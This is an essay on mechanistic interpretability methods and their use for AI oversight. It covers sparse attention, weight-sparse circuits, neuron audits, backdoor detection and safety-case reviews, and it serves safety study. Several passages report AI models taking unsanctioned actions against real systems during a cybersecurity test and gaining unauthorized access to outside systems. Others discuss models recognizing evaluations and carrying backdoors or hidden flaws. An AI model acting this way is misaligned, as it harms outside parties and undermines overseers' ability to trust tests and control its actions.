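He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a stand-in that computes its own attention patterns. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of small ones that each read one direction and write one direction. A small head's activity is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_V^T x_j)$$

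and it writes $z_i\, w_O$ into the stream. The sum shows how much each earlier token contributed. Training minimizes the difference between the stand-in's output and the original layer's. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 in each layer, and only the 64 most active ones write at any position. Llama-3.1-8B gets about 32,000 per layer, with 128 active.

Lorsa recovered narrower versions of known heads. One performs induction only for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from two of Pythia's original induction heads. Others complete acronyms, count upward or act as attention sinks. In Llama, several small heads work together on sums. For "36 + 62 =", three of them respond to the first number:

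- one if it lies between 27 and 43
- one if it ends in 4, 5 or 6
- one if it ends in 6, 7 or 8

Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads pick out 62 in the same way, from its last digit and two overlapping ranges.

He et al. estimated that about half of the small heads in Pythia draw mainly on one original head, a quarter on two, and the rest on three or more. The paper's main text gives a lower figure for small heads spread over several original heads, about 25%. So the evidence for shared computations comes from two quite different replacements for the original components, though both could split a single computation in the model into several.

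In one set of tests on Pythia, Lorsa left 11 to 12% of the variance in the attention output unexplained. This was generally more than a sparse autoencoder trained on the same output left, but the autoencoder has an easier task because its input is the output it has to rebuild. Most of Lorsa's small heads never became active. When GPT-4o described the active ones and used the descriptions to predict their behavior, Lorsa did better than the autoencoder in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15.

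The small heads are simple only on the output side. Reducing their queries and keys below the original 64 dimensions made Lorsa much worse, which fits Anthropic's trouble with single directions. Lorsa therefore keeps all 64 dimensions and saves parameters by having each group of 64 small heads share one set of query and key weights. Each layer then has 96 distinct attention patterns, and heads that share a pattern don't always have related functions.

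Explaining why a small head attends where it does still requires a method such as QK attribution. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool that combines Lorsa with QK attribution. The tool replaces the attention layers of Qwen3-1.7B with Lorsa and the MLPs with transcoders, and lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute to each small head's attention.

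A stand-in can also match the model's output while computing it differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 study, tested transcoders whose features write to several later layers. In a toy model with a known mechanism, these transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the model's behavior. Testing on new data might expose such shortcuts, but Lange points out that it can't always. For example, two models could both multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

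### Closing most attention connections

If the model itself becomes simpler, an explanation no longer has to pass through a stand-in. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, from December 2025, does this for attention by adding a gate to every pair of positions in a trained model. The gate $g_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i^T k_j)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The head's output becomes

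$$h_i = W_O \sum_j g_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Further training penalizes the expected number of open gates, while a constraint keeps the prediction loss at or below a chosen target. The penalty grows when the loss is below the target and shrinks when it is above.

| model | connections left | loss before | target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

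Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so perplexity rose by about 2% in GPT-2 and 4% in OLMo. The texts were short, at 64 and 512 tokens. In GPT-2, a head averages far fewer than one open connection per token, so at most positions it adds nothing.

For example, a small model trained on two-digit addition without the penalty spread information about every digit over all positions. With the penalty, the first layer attended from each digit of the answer to the digits being added, and the second layer attended to a carried 1 only when there was one.

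To compare circuits in the larger models, the researchers ranked components by their individual effect and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the preference for the right answer. On a task that involves copying a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, while the original needed 61. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Attribution graphs also took minutes instead of hours to compute, because a closed connection has exactly zero effect and needs no calculation.

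Because the gate acts after the softmax, a token behind a closed gate still competes for attention and can reduce the share that a token behind an open gate receives. The formula hides this influence, and a map of open connections would omit it, just as a list of skip-gram rules omits the absence rules in GPT-2.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The matrices start out dense and usually reach their final sparsity halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. This training forces the model to learn units that work with few connections, whereas pruning the virtual weights of a finished model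 leaves its units unchanged.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks that each have two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to end a string. To find the circuit for a task, they learned an on-off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel (one entry of a query, key or value), or one channel of the residual stream as a layer reads or writes it. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activity. They searched for the fewest nodes that keep the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

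Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the key is 5 on the opening mark and 0 on 20 other tokens, and the query is 1. The opening mark then receives $e^5/(e^5 + 20)$, or 88%, of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.88 or −0.88, and the sign indicates which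 mark should close the string.

This head's query is the same for both kinds of string, so it doesn't match one token against another. A second circuit does match tokens, to track whether a variable named `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that sets its type. When the name appears again, a later head matches it against that copy and retrieves the type. The researchers are less certain of this account. The channels involved have 100 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the main parts of the string circuit, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

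Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. However, Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect these models ever to be as capable as frontier models.

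Another option, which takes less compute, is to leave the model dense and make only its description sparse. As Gao explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Jacobian sparse autoencoders try to limit how many features affect one another. One can also train transcoders with sparse connections by penalizing the links between their features. But such a description may leave out a connection that the model has, whereas a zero weight in a sparse model means that the connection is actually absent.

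### Small circuits that misstate the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of the three tasks, but only two did on the third, which was to decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found four kinds of failure when checking whether they matched what the full models did.

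Drori tested the search on a nonsense task, looking for a circuit that continues "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". The model had no reason to have learned this task, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the sensible version, which predicts "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

In the full model, one head attends from the last token to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the only values left are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. It therefore omits the attention step that finds the name.

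Pruning changed the roles of some nodes. One was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning.

Pruning can leave a model that follows the wrong rule. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should predict "him", the pronoun for the first name. Drori pruned the model using only prompts where the two names differed in gender, so "choose the opposite of the second name's gender" worked equally well. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender, and on those prompts the full model was right 81% of the time. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced models that followed the wrong rule.

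Normalization explains part of this. Suppose the full model's last vector has length 10, with a component of 1 towards the right answer. If pruning keeps that component but shrinks the vector to length 2, the component after normalization is five times as large as in the full model, so a weak contribution looks decisive. Holding the normalization fixed made the circuits much larger and led to better rules in one model but worse ones in another.

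Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, an important difference from OpenAI's experiments, which set them to their average. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter found the changed roles convincing but was surprised that zeroing gave smaller circuits, because their own team had generally found the opposite. Another, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar failures and recommended letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to restore, as VPD does.

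Gao and colleagues had already written that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. For the three circuits they studied by hand, they also checked their descriptions by changing individual activations, which takes about a day of work per circuit. Drori's results therefore cast the most doubt on circuits that nobody has checked this way, and on using circuit size alone to measure readability.

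Another approach tries to explain each nonzero weight individually, without pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested OpenAI's code model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and the dense model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. According to Lin and colleagues, the project first aimed to write a short program for each weight that predicts the texts on which removing that weight matters.

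### From the rebuilt model back to the original

Even a perfect account of a sparse model could be wrong about a dense one. Sparse post-training starts from the original model's weights, and the researchers found it useful to penalize differences from that model's predictions, but the penalty on connections is meant to make the model reorganize its attention. The 9 heads that copy letters in the sparse GPT-2 may work the same way as the 61 heads that do this in the original, or they may use a different method.

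To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before each attention layer and MLP. Each bridge is a pair of maps that translate activations between the models, one in each direction. During training, they also ran hybrids that start in one model, cross a single bridge and finish in the other, and they penalized any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

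They then changed one channel in the sparse model and used the bridge to carry the change to the dense model. In a prompt with a double quotation mark, they set the channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single quotation mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

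These two cases, which the researchers chose by hand, show that the dense model uses the same information as the sparse model at roughly the same depth, but not that it computes that information in the same way. The bridges compare the models only between layers, so one head in the sparse model could correspond to five in the dense model that together do the same computation. Bridging a whole frontier model would also take too much compute, and Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving refusal.

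A circuit can also be tested by the mistakes it predicts in other models. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, one sparse model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. In 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full sparse model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the dense models are also sensitive to length, though a different mechanism that weakens over long texts could produce the same error.

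## What should explanations used for oversight be about?

Checking the description of one circuit in a sparse model took OpenAI's researchers about a day. That may be a fair price after a serious incident, but nobody could pay it for every reply a deployed model gives. Which unit of explanation to use therefore depends on what an overseer wants to do, and there are at least five such jobs:

- noticing a known warning sign while a model is in use
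- explaining one incident
- predicting what a model will do on inputs unlike those anyone has studied
- checking what a round of training changed
- supporting a claim that a model is safe

| unit | coverage | faithfulness | prediction on new inputs | do local accounts add up? | cost on a large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature | activations at chosen points, with some error | matches the activations, not necessarily the computation | uncertain on text unlike the dictionary's training data | yes, to the activation minus the error | training a dictionary; reading one feature is cheap |
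| neuron | MLPs only | part of the model itself | descriptions predict strong activity fairly well | yes, to the MLP's output | no training, but hundreds of thousands may matter per token |
| head | attention only | part of the model, though heads share jobs | poor if the head follows several rules | outputs add up | about a thousand heads in a 7-billion-parameter model |
| query-key pair | attention scores | depends on the dictionary used | often specific to one prompt | scores add up, shares of attention don't | millions of possible pairs |
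| weight subcomponent | the matrices someone has split | withstands moderate searches for failures, not long ones | largely untested | designed to | full decompositions only of small models |
| whole circuit | one behavior | varies, and small circuits can mislead | good in a few cases | usually not | up to a day of work per behavior |

We can't explain why a head attended to a word by describing a neuron, or what an MLP did with that word afterwards by describing a query-key pair. A circuit can include parts of every kind, but it is unclear where one circuit ends and another begins. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that drawing that boundary is the hard part of the problem, and that researchers need a clearer account of what counts as a computation in a network.

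### A warning sign someone already knows

The simplest monitor that looks inside a model is a linear probe. Researchers collect texts with and without the warning sign, record the residual stream vector $x$ for each, and fit a direction $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$\sigma(w^T x + b)$$

is close to 1 when the sign is present and close to 0 when it is absent. A feature in a simple sparse autoencoder has nearly the same form, $\max(0,\, e^T x + b)$, and costs about as much to read. The difference lies in how researchers get the direction. They fit a probe to the warning sign itself, whereas a dictionary learns to rebuild activations and may spread the sign over several features or miss it.

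We would therefore expect probes to do better wherever labeled examples exist. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline when Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages. DeepMind lowered the priority of sparse autoencoder research in March 2025, and its interpretability researchers now favor judging methods by their performance on practical tasks. Such tasks have a right answer and a simpler method to compare against, so a readable but wrong explanation is less likely to be accepted. But a detection task tests only detection, so a method that does worse than a probe on it could still be better at explaining why something happened.

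The best argument for probes and features is that a monitor only has to detect correctly whether the sign it looks for is present. Haiku's "correct answer" feature is equally useful to a monitor however the model checked the answer, as long as the feature stays reliable.

Neurons offer a third option when nobody has labeled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open models, based on the texts that activate them, automated descriptions of them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also steered the models' behavior about as well as trained methods.

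Any monitor for a widely used model has to process a very large number of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. A monitor that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the transcripts would have raised about 481,000 false alarms, so it makes sense to follow a first check that uses little compute with a second that uses more, whatever unit the monitor reads.

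These scans examined only text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects text to become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In December 2026, Lindsey listed monitoring internal activity among the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly to decompose models fully into parts.

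More detailed explanations can still help someone choose what to monitor. In the audit of Claude Haiku 4.5, connections between features helped distinguish a feature for acting on desperation from features for discussing it. A researcher only has to do this work once, after which the monitor can read a single direction.

### Explaining one incident

On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic normally includes in generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined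 the transcript of one of these nine runs in depth and then considered the other eight.

A good explanation has to distinguish those nine runs from the other 34. The internet access and the missing safeguards were conditions of the test, so they explain why the actions were possible but not why they occurred in only some runs.

In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated in September, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In such a case, the model might represent an outside system as part of the simulation, or it might represent the system as real and attack it anyway. An investigator could look for a feature or neuron that is active on real systems, but would also need to know whether it influenced the model's next action.

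This gap can be large, as it was when Haiku withheld answers. Its "correct answer" features usually still marked the right option, but a refusal feature kept the attention heads from reliably attending to it. Lindsey likewise writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision.

An explanation has to meet fewer requirements for this job than for the others. The transcript is fixed, so researchers can rerun the model on it, suppress a suspected cause, and see whether the action becomes less likely. The explanation only has to hold for that one prompt. It also doesn't have to rely on a dictionary, because Arora and colleagues built a method that traces circuits end to end through MLP neurons.

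The main difficulty is the length of an agent's transcript, which can run to many thousands of tokens. Even the graph for a single closing bracket in a four-layer model had 158 subcomponents. Someone has to judge which tokens were decisive before tracing anything, and a different judgment may lead to a different explanation.

### How far neurons can take an overseer

Neurons have an advantage over learned units because they are already in the model, so no one has to train a second network and check whether it computes the same thing. The objection to using neurons used to be that nobody could interpret them. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

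In October 2026, Cammarata gave very different figures from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. In the image model InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the same size and training data. Neurons in smaller versions of the network covered broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car.

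These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that activates strongly for the Titanic and weakly for things like stories of other voyages and technologies of the period, such as steam engines. Someone who counts the weak activations would need a broader label than "the Titanic".

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions more directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents run experiments and describe each neuron in words, and then gave the description to another model:

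- The second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- It also estimated the neuron's activity token by token. Where the neuron was highly active, these estimates recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be recovered.
- The descriptions were precise enough to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

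The third test is the most impressive because it required predictions about text that did not yet exist. The first is easier than it sounds because random text contains few near misses. Also, 95% accuracy isn't enough to find rare events. Suppose a neuron is active in one of every 1,000 passages, and a judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. The judge will flag about 51 of the 1,000 passages, and only about one of those flags will be correct.

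A neuron's output can be easier to summarize than the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap found one neuron in Llama 3.1-8B that adds "John" for two unrelated questions, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's activating texts didn't mention John. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. So an overseer may be able to read how a model stores a fact but still be unable to remove it by editing one or two neurons.

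The number of neurons is a bigger obstacle to full coverage. inneratom-ai found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. The number also rose with model size in three other families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. Many large models divide their MLPs into "experts" and use a router to send each token to a few of them. In two such models, inneratom-ai traced much of the neurons' apparent selectivity to the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked whether this applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

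Neurons therefore suit tasks where someone can select a few of them, such as building a detector. An explanation of every neuron that mattered to a long answer would be too large to read, and it would still leave out the attention heads.

### Inputs nobody has studied

Bushnaq and colleagues give two practical reasons for describing a network's parameters instead of its activations. Transcoders and similar methods replace part of the network with functions of a different form, which makes it hard to know which weights to edit and hard to predict what the network will do on a different kind of text.

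A single neuron shows the second problem. Suppose the neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and every text in a study gives it an input between 0 and 1. The description "the output equals the input" fits the data perfectly. If a new text gives the neuron an input of −2, this description predicts −2, but the neuron outputs 0. Calculating the output from the activation function and weights would have given 0, because they are the same on every text.

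This is an advantage, but the weights alone are not an explanation. Anyone with the weights can predict the model's output on a new text by running the model. An overseer needs a description short enough to reason about, and shortening the description makes it depend on data again. In VPD, the subcomponents and leftover pieces still add up to the original weights, but a separate network learns from training texts which pieces are needed for each input. This network may be wrong about a new kind of text.

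Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that a network uses different parts on different inputs. They acknowledge that a network without such separate parts could not be decomposed this way, and that whether real networks have "ground truth" mechanisms at all is a philosophical question.

The tests so far support explanations about parameters less clearly than the argument does. A longer search found that removing supposedly unneeded subcomponents in certain ways ruined the model's predictions, and with enough examples, ordinary finetuning edited emoticons more cleanly than the manual method. But VPD is designed to make local explanations combine, which is rarely a goal of other methods.

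Some accounts have correctly predicted behavior on new inputs without a full decomposition. The circuit for closing brackets in a sparse model implied that models would misjudge long nested lists, and dense models did. By contrast, the attributions for Haiku's year head suggested a broader rule than the head follows. Both predictions were testable because they specified inputs on which the account might fail.

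The same test applies to neuron descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire studies, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up the field hoping to explain, and even anticipate, harmful behavior that appears in unexpected situations outside the training data. Finding that most neurons have one main job on ordinary text is a weaker result. According to the reply, nobody outside the leading companies can check whether these methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures, but at least some of the methods will probably carry over.

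### What a round of training changed

Checking a finetuned model is easier than explaining a model from scratch if the auditor also has the version from before finetuning. Suppose finetuning plants a backdoor by changing one matrix:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} + 3\, u\, t^T$$

Here $t$ is a direction that only a trigger phrase produces and $u$ is a direction that makes a harmful reply more likely, each of length 1. On text without the trigger, $t^T x$ is zero and the matrix gives the same output as before, so no probe, feature dictionary or behavioral test would reveal a difference. With the trigger, if $t^T x = 2$, the change adds $6u$ to the output. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one exposes the change without any text, because the difference has only one nonzero singular value, 3, with singular vectors $u$ and $t$.

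Real finetuning usually changes many weights slightly, so the auditor needs units for describing the difference. Neurons are convenient because finetuning starts from the old weights, which gives every neuron a counterpart in the earlier model. If two dictionaries were trained separately on the two models, their features would not automatically have counterparts.

Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in this way in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws. Some models had backdoors, and others showed emergent misalignment (training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more broadly) or subliminal learning (a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs). Finetuning had reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors, and Shone and Dunlap used it to build auditing methods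 that work from the weights.

A change is easier to interpret when finetuning reuses existing neurons, because an auditor can describe a neuron's function before finetuning and then examine what its new weights do with that function. This would help less if finetuning created a mechanism with no counterpart in the old model. Success on planted flaws also doesn't show how often an auditor would find a flaw nobody knew to look for.

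Their second case study concerns unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They examined published models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information, so the models did worse on questions about it. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the unlearning generalized, it seemed to work much like a backdoor. An overseer who relied on the lower test scores would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

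Another option is to compare whole networks, as tensor similarity did for the house-number classifier with a backdoor. But that method required bilinear layers, while neuron comparison works on ordinary language models. Both methods require the earlier weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Is there a short explanation to find?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the search for mechanisms will ever succeed. In May 2025, they compared AI models to the weather and the human mind, which scientists study through large-scale patterns rather than molecules or single neurons. A leading model's weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph of less than a kilobyte could capture its behavior, they argue, someone could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same thing.

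Their most serious point for oversight is that any short description leaves something out, and what it leaves out is likely to be unusual behavior, where many of the risks lie. They also point to promising results that later weakened. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared on another dataset. In 2023, DeepMind spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the parts it had identified worked less well after a small change to the task's format.

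This argument matters more for some uses of explanations than for others. An investigator who explains why Haiku repeated "Sally" doesn't have to compress the whole model, and researchers can test the explanation by intervening. The compression argument is much harder to answer when the goal is to predict behavior on all possible inputs. Even the sparse, carefully trained models in OpenAI's experiments yielded circuits for narrow tasks, and some small circuits in similar models misrepresented what the full model did.

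AI agents weaken one premise of the argument, that a person must be able to hold the explanation in mind. Agents already write and test neuron descriptions, and a program could search millions of descriptions for one that matters. However, the overseer would then depend on the agents' work and need a way to check it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for concepts in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. In practice, this is close to using probes and steering directions. They argue that individual parts explain little, because models can keep much of their behavior even after researchers remove whole layers. This redundancy also makes steering results harder to interpret, because changing a direction can alter a model's behavior even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction.

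### What a claim of safety rests on today

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out the company's case that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The argument has eight main claims. Three of them concern what the models are capable of or inclined to do:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can conceal.
- Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
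- Expected harm is low from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

The other claims cover known misalignment, safeguards, deliberately engineered misalignment and whether Anthropic has considered the right threats. Anthropic supports the second claim by citing experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. It does not claim in any of the eight that anyone understands how the models compute their decisions.

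The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed this argument in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They put less weight on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

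The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the review challenges the method but still affirms that the risk is low.

METR had relied on similar evidence before. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible. It expressed moderate confidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with that risk level, relying on the model's limited capabilities and on experience with earlier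 models. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, it based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without a major incident.

Evidence that a model can't do something becomes weaker as models improve, and a record of good behavior is less informative if new situations differ from old ones. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent test runs, its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but only in situations like the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI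 systems might try to undermine human control.

An explanation of mechanisms could in principle fill this gap, since the weights are the same inside and outside a test. But to rule out a harmful mechanism, the explanation would have to cover the whole model, because any unexplained part could contain one. No unit of explanation comes close to covering a large model. Even in the small model that VPD decomposed, the pieces counted as necessary were much worse at predicting text than the full model.

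Interpretability can already address narrower doubts within a safety argument. For example, an overseer could find the features or neurons that are active when a model recognizes a test, suppress them, and see whether the model still behaves well. If its behavior gets worse, its good test results depended on that recognition. If nothing changes, the result is more ambiguous, because other parts of the model may have compensated. Later heads seem to have done this when researchers steered the heads that help Haiku repeat a name.
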